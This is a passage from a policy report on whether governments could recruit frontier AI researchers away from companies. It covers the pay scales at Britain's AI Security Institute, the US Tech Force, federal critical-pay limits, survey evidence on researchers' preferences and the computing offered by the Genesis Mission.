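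The founders hope for something like this. The Élysée presents EFAI as a way to keep AI talent in Europe and create a new generation of start-ups, and the earlier initiative planned to hand over promising work once private investors could support it. A researcher who might have gone to California in 2027 could spend three years at EFAI, publish the results and then found a company in Paris. American developers would have one fewer recruit, at least for a while. But they could read everything the researcher published, and in 2030 they would have to compete with the new company to hire the same people.

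If EFAI publishes its methods, it may also bring competitors closer together. Suppose there are ten useful training tricks, and the leading company knows eight while its closest rival knows five. If EFAI finds four of the ten at random and publishes them, the leader can expect to learn 0.8 new tricks and the rival two. The expected gap falls from three tricks to 1.8. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller gap makes the race more dangerous.

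Publication does weaken one motive for poaching, because nobody needs to hire a rival's employee to learn a method that is already public. A laboratory that regularly rediscovered and published the companies' secrets could reduce the premium for poaching, but it would give up containment. Much of the premium would also remain, since a paper rarely includes all the tacit knowledge needed to make a method work at full scale.

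The politics around EFAI do not suggest restraint. When President Emmanuel Macron closed the Paris conference where the leaders launched it, he said of Europe's AI efforts that "we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). He was speaking about a much larger set of industrial projects, not EFAI's research. But a government that funds a laboratory for the sake of technological independence is unlikely to ask it to slow down while American and Chinese companies continue.

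The Centre for Future Generations makes a better case for the laboratory's influence on safety. A non-profit institution does not have to release a product every few months, so its researchers could spend longer on making AI reliable. That should make EFAI's own systems safer, but it would not give OpenAI or Google a reason to take more time unless EFAI found safety methods they could adopt without falling behind.

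EFAI is therefore a new entrant, though at first a minor one. The centre cites an estimate that from 2027 only organisations with budgets in the billions will be able to train frontier models. EFAI will open that year with perhaps €200 million a year and some public computing, so it is unlikely to compete with the leading companies soon. For the same reason, it cannot hire enough of their researchers to slow them. With a budget on the scale of the blueprint, at least 50 times as large per year, Europe could hire enough people to weaken some private developers, but it would also have the means to race against the rest.

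## Whom governments have hired, and at what pay

Other public employers have already tried to recruit in the market EFAI will enter. Britain has hired about a hundred AI specialists, some of them from leading developers, for a small fraction of what companies pay. The United States set out to hire 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, and about half were at work by November 2026.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

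Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Its staff test advanced AI models, often before release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2026), reports that AISI has grown to more than 100 technical staff and tested more than 30 models.

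An AI Security Institute job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*, gives the pay for each technical grade. The last column applies the advertised pension rate of 28.97 per cent of base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
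| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

The technical allowance is effectively extra salary, which staff can spend as they like. It lets the institute pay its best-paid researchers £145,000, nearly double their base salary of £74,605. It also saves money on pensions, because the employer contributes only on the base. At the same rate, the contribution on the full £145,000 would be about £42,000.

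Even with the allowance, the top grade earns about a sixteenth of what OpenAI's British arm spends on its average employee. A Level 7 researcher promoted to head of the institute would gain at most £17,500 a year, since the AI Security Institute's advertisement for that post, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500.

The institute also needed an exception to normal hiring rules, which require civil service employers to hold a fair and open competition for each post. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AISI wanted people who were used to starting a new job within a week of applying. The law allows exceptions when the civil service needs them. In 2024 the institute approached the commission, which regulates civil service hiring, and they tried out "Class Approvals", which let AISI appoint a small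 number of people without open competition if the jobs and the selection process stayed within agreed limits. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored the results, then raised the number of exceptions and offered the method to other public bodies.

The commission does not give AISI's average hiring time, and it helped to run the project that it praises in its article. AISI says its process for technical staff includes one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, so it probably takes longer than a week. But the exceptions show that a government can loosen its hiring rules for a small group of specialists without passing a new law.

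### Who came and who left

Several of the institute's senior people came from frontier developers. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, left Google DeepMind to join, and Jade Leung, its former chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, says that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Some call their time there a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who heads the team that attacks AI safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

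Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, agree that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries, but they rely on the Civil Service Commission's article for this, so their view adds little independent support. The staff's backgrounds are better evidence, because someone who has led a team at OpenAI or DeepMind could earn more than £145,000 elsewhere.

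Keeping such people has been harder. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped to create the institute, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls his job there the best of his career but says he is leaving after about two years for family reasons. He planned to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and found a non-profit to research how to prevent misaligned AI. The institute's careers page lists Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director.

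Leung stepped down as full-time chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office said in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. That month, the Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that several AISI employees had taken leave because of mental strain.

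A few well-known departures from a staff of more than 100 can't establish a turnover rate, but they suggest that senior people treat the institute as a post for a few years, as the phrase "tour of duty" implies. Neither Irving nor Leung cited money as a reason for the change, and neither announced a move to a frontier developer. For slowing the talent race, this is better than losing them to OpenAI, but a programme meant to contain know-how would need its senior staff to stay much longer.

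AISI has less to lose when researchers leave than a public developer would. According to The Star, its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, but the institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be true, since a company can explain its safeguards to outside testers without revealing how it trains its models. A departing tester may therefore know a lot about how a model fails but little about how to build the next one.

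This access also depends on the companies' goodwill, because British law does not compel them to share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days. AISI lists early access as a benefit in its job advertisements, so a longer interruption could have hurt recruitment as well as testing.

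### The US Tech Force

The American programme, the US Tech Force, began on 15 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025) reported that it would recruit 1,000 AI experts. The term "experts" was generous, since the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal staffing, mainly wanted early-career software and data engineers to spend two years modernising government systems.

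Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) is the source of the often-repeated figure that only ten people had started work by May. It also reports that agencies had hired another 170 to 190 people who had not yet started. Federal News Network's *First Look* (2026) gives the number of applications, and FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives the latest total.

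| Date in 2026 | Progress | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | 35,000 expressions of interest, just under 10,000 applications | Federal News Network |
| Mid-April | More than 700 candidates offered to agencies | FedScoop |
| May | 180 to 200 hired, 10 at work | Nextgov/FCW |
| June | About 60 at work | FedScoop |
| 17 November | About 500 at work | FedScoop |

Scott Kupor, who runs OPM, had hoped to have all 1,000 people as early as the end of March. Between June and November the programme added roughly 90 people a month. At that rate it would reach 1,000 in about May 2027, more than a year after the date he had hoped for.

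The programme had plenty of applicants, so the delays came mostly from the government's side. OPM tested candidates centrally and gave agencies shared lists of those who passed, but agencies were not used to hiring from such lists, and their personnel offices were unsure which rules applied. For example, laid-off federal employees normally get priority for jobs they are qualified to do, and the administration had just pushed out almost 20,000 technology workers. Kupor said that rule did not cover Tech Force. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote in an August post that the preference federal employers must give to military veterans had made hiring difficult. His superiors temporarily placed him on leave after the post.

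Funding was also a problem. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, recommends that Congress give agencies specific funding to hire the fellows. It also suggests that OPM match people to agencies so that agencies do not compete for the best candidates. Bidding between departments would be inconsistent with a government policy meant to calm bidding between companies.

Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000. Recruits enter at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main federal pay scale, although someone familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lack the usual experience for that grade. The US Digital Corps, an older programme for young technologists, starts its fellows in Washington at $86,000. Tech Force's higher pay should help with recruitment but could annoy experienced colleagues who earn less, as the wartime salary rules did at Los Alamos.

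These salaries are close to AISI's top grade, which pays about $195,000, but they go to much less experienced people. OPM plans, among other things, to have its own recruits look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. That work may be valuable, but losing someone who could do it would hardly affect a frontier developer.

OPM does not expect most recruits to make a career in government. About 40 companies, including Amazon Web Services and the chipmaker Nvidia, have agreed to take part in Tech Force, partly to assure applicants that employers will value the experience afterwards. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for recruits to stay. Without the bill, most will return to the private sector after two years. Kupor also plans separate recruiting tracks for individual departments, according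 to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026).

### Keeping shares while working for the government

Tech Force also borrows managers from its partner companies under an unusual pay arrangement. A manager takes leave from the company and becomes a full-time federal employee, but keeps deferred compensation, such as the shares that technology companies often give employees in instalments over several years. Employees who resign usually lose any instalments they have not yet received. The Justice Department approved the arrangement in a March 2026 memo.

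An AI researcher due $3 million in shares each year would forfeit $6 million by resigning for a two-year government job, about 15 times the $400,000 that Tech Force pays at most over the same period. No public salary scale could make up that loss, but a researcher on leave could avoid it if the company let the shares keep vesting.

The arrangement worries ethics specialists. US criminal law generally forbids federal employees to accept outside pay for their government work. It also forbids them to take part in official decisions that affect their own finances. Someone due to receive $6 million in shares from an AI company has a strong interest in decisions about AI contracts, safety tests or export controls.

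Federal employees with such a conflict can usually stay out of the decision, ask for a waiver or sell the shares. Those who have to sell can often postpone the tax on their gains by putting the money into government bonds or diversified funds. But shares that a company has promised and not yet delivered are hard to sell, and a frontier AI researcher who stayed out of every decision affecting a former employer would be of limited use to a public AI project.

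Divestment can be very expensive, even when it is possible. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. He called the choice "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 investors expected it to be valued at $900 billion. At that price, $100,000 of shares from early 2023 would be worth up to $22.5 million, depending on how many new shares the company had issued since.

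Letting researchers keep their shares would solve the problem of attracting them but undermine the policy's main purpose. A researcher on leave would still have a financial reason to want the old company to win, and a job there to return to. As with a secondment, any slowdown would end when the researchers went back, perhaps with know-how from colleagues who came from other companies.

### The $400,000 exception

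The US government can pay some specialists much more than Tech Force does. Since 1990 the law has allowed higher salaries for posts that agencies consider critical. OPM can approve up to $253,100 in 2026, and the president can approve more. OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* announces that President Trump has allowed salaries of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts. According to OPM, no earlier administration had asked a president to go above the usual limit.

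The new salaries are for people who can arrange investments in critical minerals, semiconductors, shipyards and other supply chains. OPM expects the Commerce Department, the Export-Import Bank and similar agencies to hire specialists in investment, engineering, finance and law. These specialists will also be able to use the Tech Force arrangement for deferred compensation. An engineer who understands chip factories might qualify, but the directive does not create $400,000 jobs for people who train AI models.

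A president could presumably make a similar exception for AI researchers. The law limits critical pay to 800 posts and 400 are already set aside, which would leave at most 400 more, enough to staff a small frontier laboratory. The salary would be about double AISI's highest, but still less than a third of what Anthropic spends on its average employee.

### Pay at contractor-run laboratories

Contractor-run national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Livermore have more freedom in setting pay because their scientists are not civil servants. The contractor sets salaries by comparing them with what other employers pay for similar work. The Energy Department reimburses the contractor if the pay is reasonable and within overall limits the department has approved. A laboratory can therefore argue that machine-learning researchers belong to a different market from chemists or accountants.

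The government still caps how much of a contractor employee's pay it will reimburse. A 2013 law set the cap at $487,000 a year. The cap rises with wages and has since passed $600,000, and agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. A contractor that wanted to pay more without an exception would have to cover the difference itself.

A national laboratory could in principle offer an AI researcher about three times AISI's top salary without new legislation. But few of its scientists earn close to that much, and a laboratory that paid it to 50 newcomers would have to explain this to thousands of physicists and engineers. A separate AI laboratory with its own contract and pay scale might work better.

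Federal conflict-of-interest laws also apply mainly to government employees, so laboratory staff follow the contractor's rules instead. A contractor could be more flexible than the government about shares, but only within limits, because a public laboratory whose leading researchers held large stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic would struggle to persuade anyone that it was independent of those companies.

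### Evaluators, administrators and builders

People who build frontier models decide how to train them and then run the training. Evaluators test models that others have built, and administrators manage computer systems, contracts or investments. AISI mainly employs evaluators and other safety researchers. Tech Force hires engineers for ordinary government software, and the $400,000 posts are mostly for dealmakers. None of these schemes employs people to build the next frontier model.

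Some of AISI's evaluators could have been building frontier models instead. Suppose 20 of its technical staff would otherwise be doing frontier research in the market of 3,000 described earlier. If companies try hard to keep their researchers and higher pay draws in newcomers, hiring those 20 would reduce the companies' research staff by about three. If there were no newcomers, the reduction would be 20, which is still less than 1 per cent.

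The people who leave companies for a safety institute also probably worry more about the dangers of AI than the colleagues who stay. A developer that loses them may train its next model just as quickly, with fewer people inside to argue for more testing, so their move does not necessarily slow the race. AISI can make up for some of their absence by finding faults from outside, and The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested.

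AISI's success in recruiting evaluators is therefore weak evidence that a government could recruit builders on similar pay. Evaluators can do important work at AISI with access to a company's finished model, but builders need the chips to train one. Irving found far more room for independent safety research than he had expected when he left DeepMind. But he thinks a company is the easiest place to do research that needs complete access to the inner workings of the most advanced models, or full-scale reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results.

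Other governments may find it hard to repeat Britain's experience, even when hiring evaluators. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star. If it spent all of that on staff and matched Anthropic's average spending per employee, it could employ seven people.

### What 500 researchers would cost

A laboratory set up to build frontier models, or to keep many of the people who build them out of companies, might employ 500 researchers. The next table compares their total pay with AISI's annual budget of £66 million, or about $89 million. It excludes pensions, offices, computing and other staff.

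| Pay per researcher | Where the figure comes from | Annual cost for 500 | Multiple of AISI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Lowest Tech Force salary | $75 million | 0.8 |
| $195,000 | AISI's top technical grade | $98 million | 1.1 |
| $400,000 | Highest critical position pay | $200 million | 2.3 |
| $1 million | Somewhat below Anthropic's average cost per employee | $500 million | 5.6 |
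| $5 million | A quarter of the largest reported Google DeepMind retention packages | $2.5 billion | 28 |

Hiring 500 researchers at public-sector pay would cost little more than AISI does now, if that many good ones would accept the pay. AISI's whole budget would cover 89 people at $1 million each, or 17 at $5 million each, with nothing left for computing or research grants.

Britain has also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million (about $670 million) to support British AI companies. Paying 500 researchers $1 million each would use about three-quarters of that in one year. The companies the unit supports can spend some of the money on hiring, so Britain is helping more private employers compete for the same people AISI wants.

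The figures are small beside the cost of building frontier AI. Even $2.5 billion is less than 1 per cent of what Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend on infrastructure in 2025. A government prepared to buy enough chips for a frontier laboratory could also afford to pay its researchers very well. The salaries would probably be harder to defend politically than the chips, because voters can compare a researcher's pay with a nurse's.

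Hiring 500 people from a market of 3,000 would also raise pay by about 28 per cent, using the earlier elasticities of 0.5 for supply and 0.1 for demand. A researcher who used to cost $1 million would then cost $1.28 million, and the government's bill would be $640 million instead of $500 million. Companies would have only 83 fewer researchers, because higher pay would attract 417 newcomers to the field. The government would in effect spend $7.7 million a year for each of those 83. If companies gave up staff more readily, with a demand elasticity of 0.5, they would have 250 fewer researchers, and the cost would fall to $2.3 million each.

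A government that mainly wanted to slow companies down might do better to hire fewer people and choose them more carefully. Each hire who could lead a large pre-training run would leave the companies with one fewer such person for a year or two. Forty of them at $20 million a year each would cost $800 million a year. The pay per person is higher than in either of the other examples, but hiring them could stop or delay several training runs. These public employees would earn about 100 times as much as AISI's best-paid researchers.

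## What researchers say they want, and what they give up for it

A public laboratory could pay less than companies if it offered something else researchers wanted badly enough. Many AI researchers hold views that ought to help a public employer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 people who had recently written AI papers. A majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and most wanted advanced models to be open source. Respondents were keen for governments to fund AI for healthcare and education, but much less keen on military AI.

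Respondents answered in the summer of 2024, and 77 per cent of them worked in universities or research organisations. The results do not cover their willingness to take a government job.

A laboratory that hoped to recruit through its mission would have to choose that mission carefully. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3 per cent named existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Malicious use, misinformation and lost jobs all came up more often. A mission to slow a dangerous race would therefore inspire a minority, though perhaps a large enough one. Three per cent of the 165,000 authors they sampled from is about 5,000 people, but few of those will have trained a frontier model.

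Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, urge scientific institutions to rely on collaboration and a shared mission instead of competing for stars with enormous salaries. But companies can offer a mission too. In July 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the most prestigious award in mathematics and minutes later announced a move to OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). A public laboratory would need to offer something that OpenAI could not, such as independence from investors or the freedom to publish.

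### Taking less pay in order to publish

Economists have tried to put a price on the freedom to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied job offers to biologists in postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs that often follow a doctorate. Many had received several offers before accepting one, so Stern could compare what different employers would pay the same person. Comparing the salaries of different people is unreliable, because companies that let their scientists publish may also hire better scientists and pay them more for that reason.

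An example with invented salaries shows why this matters.

| Biologist | Offer that allows publishing | Offer that does not | Job accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | $100,000 | $110,000 | The one that allows publishing |
| Weaker | $72,000 | $80,000 | The one that does not |

Each biologist's offers are 9 or 10 per cent lower when they allow publishing. Someone who saw only the accepted jobs would miss this, because the ones that allow publishing pay $20,000 more. Stern found a similar discount in the real offers, even when he left out university jobs, but only when he compared offers made to the same person.

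Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach later studied who accepts this trade. For *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), they asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering to compare company jobs that allowed publishing with better-paid ones that did not. Some would not give up publishing. *The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of the research covering 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give it up for no extra pay.

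The junior scientists who saw papers mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less compensation to give up publishing than those who hoped to advance knowledge. A secret laboratory could perhaps satisfy the first group with money or a prestigious job title, but it would have more trouble satisfying the second. More capable and better-trained scientists also wanted more money not to publish, so secrecy would cost a laboratory most when it recruited the best people. However, these offers were hypothetical, unlike those Stern's biologists received.

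Suppose an AI researcher would take 10 per cent less pay to be able to publish, and companies pay $1 million a year for secret work. If the jobs were otherwise alike, a public laboratory that allowed publication could hire this person for $900,000, while a secret one would have to pay the full $1 million. For 500 researchers, secrecy would add $50 million a year to the wage bill. But even $900,000 is far more than the roughly $195,000 that Britain's AI Security Institute pays at its top technical grade.

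Letting researchers publish may also attract the wrong people for a policy meant to slow companies down. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that doctoral students who preferred to work in industry had a weaker "taste for science" than those who wanted academic careers, and cared more about salary and access to resources. Researchers at frontier developers have already accepted considerable secrecy. An open laboratory might therefore recruit mostly from universities and hire few people away from those developers. Its best prospects there would probably be researchers who joined for the computing power and dislike the secrecy.

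Many AI researchers have given up some publishing for company jobs. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked academic papers to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. By 2019, 68 per cent of them worked in industry (any employer outside higher education), up from 48 per cent in 2001. Researchers who left universities for good published 65 per cent fewer papers a year but obtained more than six times as many patents. Their earnings rose by 63 per cent relative to those of similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

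That 63 per cent can't be treated as the price of giving up publishing, because the new jobs also offered different work and often more computing power, which may have been reason enough to move. The people who stayed in universities might have wanted far more than 63 per cent to leave.

### Government as an employer

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has asked AI specialists more directly about working for the government, though its surveys are several years old and the market has changed greatly since. In *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) surveyed 254 recent AI PhD graduates of leading American universities. Thirty-one per cent said they were likely to consider a government job, compared with 75 per cent for academia and 68 per cent for a large company.

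The respondents cared most about opportunities for growth, good colleagues, interesting technical problems and freedom to pursue their own research. They rated government below every other kind of employer on all of these except technical problems. They liked government jobs best for their social impact.

One of the researchers behind the survey told Federal News Network that 30 per cent was probably "plenty" to fill many of the government's needs. That is reasonable for an agency that wants a few dozen people with doctorates. Recruiters had also made little effort, since fewer than one in five respondents had ever heard from one about a government job.

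Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, asked 160 AI professionals at American companies how they felt about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. About 38 per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent were neutral, and fewer than a quarter were negative.

Their willingness depended heavily on what the project was for. The survey showed respondents different versions of a contract their company might bid for. 86 per cent were willing to work on predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, but only 42 per cent were willing to work on augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers to use in combat. About 20 people saw each version, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was too large to attribute to chance.

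The most common objection was discomfort with how the department might use the work. Respondents also disliked security clearances and limits on publishing, but fewer said looser publishing rules would make them more willing to take part. This fits Roach and Sauermann's finding that people drawn to industry care less about publishing.

Researchers also have to trust the employer offering a public mission. Only a minority of the AI professionals surveyed trusted the US government or military to develop AI in the public interest, while more than three-quarters trusted their own company. They trusted the European Union and intergovernmental organisations more than the US government, which is mildly encouraging for a multinational laboratory, though only 75 people answered the question.

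More recent evidence on working conditions comes from statisticians, a neighbouring profession. In a survey by the American Statistical Association (2026), 39 per cent of federal employees described workplace morale as good or excellent, compared with 84 per cent of people in for-profit businesses. AI researchers considering a federal job may well hear about low morale from friends who already have one.

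### Places, computers and colleagues

Location also matters, and seems to matter more than researchers expect. In the survey of people with AI doctorates, 63 per cent said it had been important when they chose their first job after graduating, although they ranked it lower when they imagined an ideal job. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a joint project of CSET and university researchers in Britain and the United States, asked 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences where they might move. According to the project's summary, the United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France. Of those five, only France is a founding member of the European Future AI Initiative, so the initiative may find it easier to keep Europeans at home than to attract people from elsewhere.

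In its last survey in this series, CSET asked researchers whether computing power or people did more to limit their work. According to the files for CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the survey ran in June and July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET reported in *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023) that, of about 400 researchers, more named talent than computing as a limit on the projects they could take on. Most of the academics did not think a lack of computing would be a major reason to leave for industry.

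If researchers feel they lack good colleagues, a public laboratory might do better to recruit whole teams, as Los Alamos did, than to make separate offers to people who haven't worked together.

### Why fewer people move than say they would

People give up nothing by saying yes in a survey. An engineer who works on a Pentagon contract keeps a company salary, shares and colleagues, but would lose all three by moving to a public laboratory. Considering a job is also only the first step towards taking it. Suppose 31 in 100 people would consider one. If half of them apply, half of the applicants get an offer and half of those with offers accept, the laboratory hires about four.

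The survey of people with AI doctorates offers some direct evidence of a gap between what researchers say they value and how they choose jobs. About half the respondents called social impact extremely important in a future job. But even among US citizens, who cared about it most, only 42 per cent recalled it as one of their main reasons for choosing their first job after graduating. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because people could rate every feature of a future job as extremely important but could pick only five reasons for the past choice. People choosing a real job also have to prioritise, though, and social impact is the main thing government can offer them.

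Intentions can also change quickly. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, found that barely half of the young American scientists they surveyed expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. If a government planned a laboratory around a survey, its likely recruits could change their minds before the laboratory opened.

Most of the people surveyed did not reply, which makes these results uncertain. The survey of people with AI doctorates went to 2,325 people, of whom 254 answered, and about 79 of those were open to a government job. The true share could be anywhere from 3 per cent, if no one else was open to one, to 92 per cent, if everyone else was. It is probably much closer to the 31 per cent found among respondents, since they resembled the whole group in gender, nationality and country of work. But people who find government interesting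 may be more likely to answer questions about careers. The Defense Department survey had an even lower response rate, at 4 per cent.

CSET later compared that survey with a 2021 RAND survey that asked 1,178 software engineers how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI. CSET pointed out that someone can be comfortable with a project without being willing to work on it. Even someone willing to work on it might not be willing to change employers to do so.

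Surveys could also underestimate what a determined government might achieve. Respondents who imagine a typical government job probably picture old computers and slow promotion, and may never have considered a well-equipped AI laboratory with a famous director. The AI Security Institute has persuaded some people to give up very large salaries, though mostly to test models rather than build them.

### The few with the highest offers

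Averages are least informative about the researchers whose departure would slow a company most. Akcigit and colleagues report that, after adjusting for inflation, annual earnings among the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while those of the top 1 per cent in academia rose from $301,000 to only $392,000. The best-paid researchers in industry went from earning about twice as much as their academic counterparts to about five times as much, and these figures predate the bidding of 2025.

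A survey can easily miss the views of researchers who could lead a large pre-training run. If 200 of the 165,000 authors in the pool used by O'Donovan and colleagues could do so, a random sample of 4,260 would include about five of them, too few to visibly affect the results.

Suppose that, in the market of 3,000 frontier researchers described earlier, 2 per cent of the 200 most sought-after people would take a public job, compared with 32 per cent of the other 2,800. That is 4 people from the first group and 896 from the second, or 30 per cent of the whole market. An official who saw only the average might expect 60 of the top 200 to accept.

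CSET's computing survey had a similar problem. Researchers who used the most computing power worried more than others about not having enough, and were more likely to want to spend extra money on it. The people a frontier laboratory most needs are presumably among them, so the average researcher's relaxed attitude to computing is a poor guide to what those recruits would demand.

The highest earners might be easier to recruit than their salaries suggest, since those who have already sold their shares can afford to work for a public salary. But a better offer can still sway people who are already wealthy.

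A government could learn more by making a few dozen real offers than by running another survey. It could vary the salary, the right to publish and the type of work, then record who accepted and what each person's current employer offered them to stay. It could then compare competing offers to the same person, as Stern did, but for the people whose choices matter most.

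## Public computing and scientific data as an attraction

A public laboratory that pays less than companies might still offer computers or data that researchers cannot get elsewhere. Governments own several of the world's fastest supercomputers. They also hold records of nuclear explosions, particle collisions and medical treatment that no company could easily buy or recreate. The American Genesis Mission is the most ambitious attempt to use such resources in AI.

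### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and the Energy Department leads it. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of science within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and unusual datasets.

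This platform includes the American Science Cloud, a secure network linking the department's laboratories and their partners. According to ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, a page from the computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, scientists can use the network to find data already prepared for AI, train large models and combine computer simulations with experiments at other sites. A chemist could in principle train a model on one laboratory's measurements, using another laboratory's supercomputer, without moving to either.

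Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). By comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is nearly $1 trillion a year. Some of the federal money may not be new. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, has denied reports that the department is taking it from other research. If those reports are right, the mission is attracting some scientists with money taken from other scientists' work.

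The mission supported 297 projects in its first year. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists 12 of the larger ones, which share $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a detailed computer model of its experimental fusion device. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its current size, and Fermilab will use AI to design microchips for extreme conditions such as space. None of these three projects involves training a general model to compete with those of the leading companies.

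Genesis therefore gives scientists resources mostly where they already work. That may be an efficient way to speed up science, but scientists who use the platform while working at a company are still part of the race for talent.

### What it means that companies supply the tools

Eleven companies have promised the mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD promised $1 billion and $500 million of this, and OpenAI promised $200 million. Anthropic and Google are also contributing.

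A computing credit lets a scientist use a company's machines up to a certain value, often calculated at the company's list price. Providing the computing can cost the company much less, so the $2.4 billion probably overstates what the companies are giving up. OpenAI's whole contribution equals about a day and a half of its planned computing spending for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at about $50 billion.

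Tools that companies supply are also a poor reason to choose a public employer over those companies. A researcher who wants to work with OpenAI's best models can join OpenAI, which will usually offer earlier and fuller access and higher pay. Genesis can offer those models together with a particle accelerator or a fusion experiment. That will appeal to someone who wants to answer a scientific question, but much less to someone who mainly wants to build a better model.

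The companies benefit too, because scientists who learn one company's tools may keep buying them when the credits run out, and the company gets to know people it might later want to hire. But the companies could withdraw or reduce their support, much as Britain's AI Security Institute briefly lost access to new American models in September. A government that relied on their contributions to attract staff would find it awkward to use those staff to slow the companies down.

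### The largest public and private machines

Official rankings make public computing look stronger than it is. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations with very precise arithmetic. In June 2026, a Chinese government machine called LineShine came first and El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, came second (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026). But training an AI model takes much more arithmetic at lower precision, and the companies with the biggest AI machines rarely enter them in the ranking. LineShine came only fourth in a test closer to AI work (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026).

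Analysts compare AI machines by how many Nvidia H100s would match their computing power. The H100 is a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. El Capitan has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI work. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips each have about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

| Machine | Owner | Status | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | US government | Running, mainly for nuclear weapons work | 44,000 |
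| Equinox | Argonne and company partners | Due in 2026 | 25,000 |
| Solstice | Argonne and company partners | Planned | 250,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | Running in May 2026 | 760,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | Expected by October 2026 | 1,000,000 |
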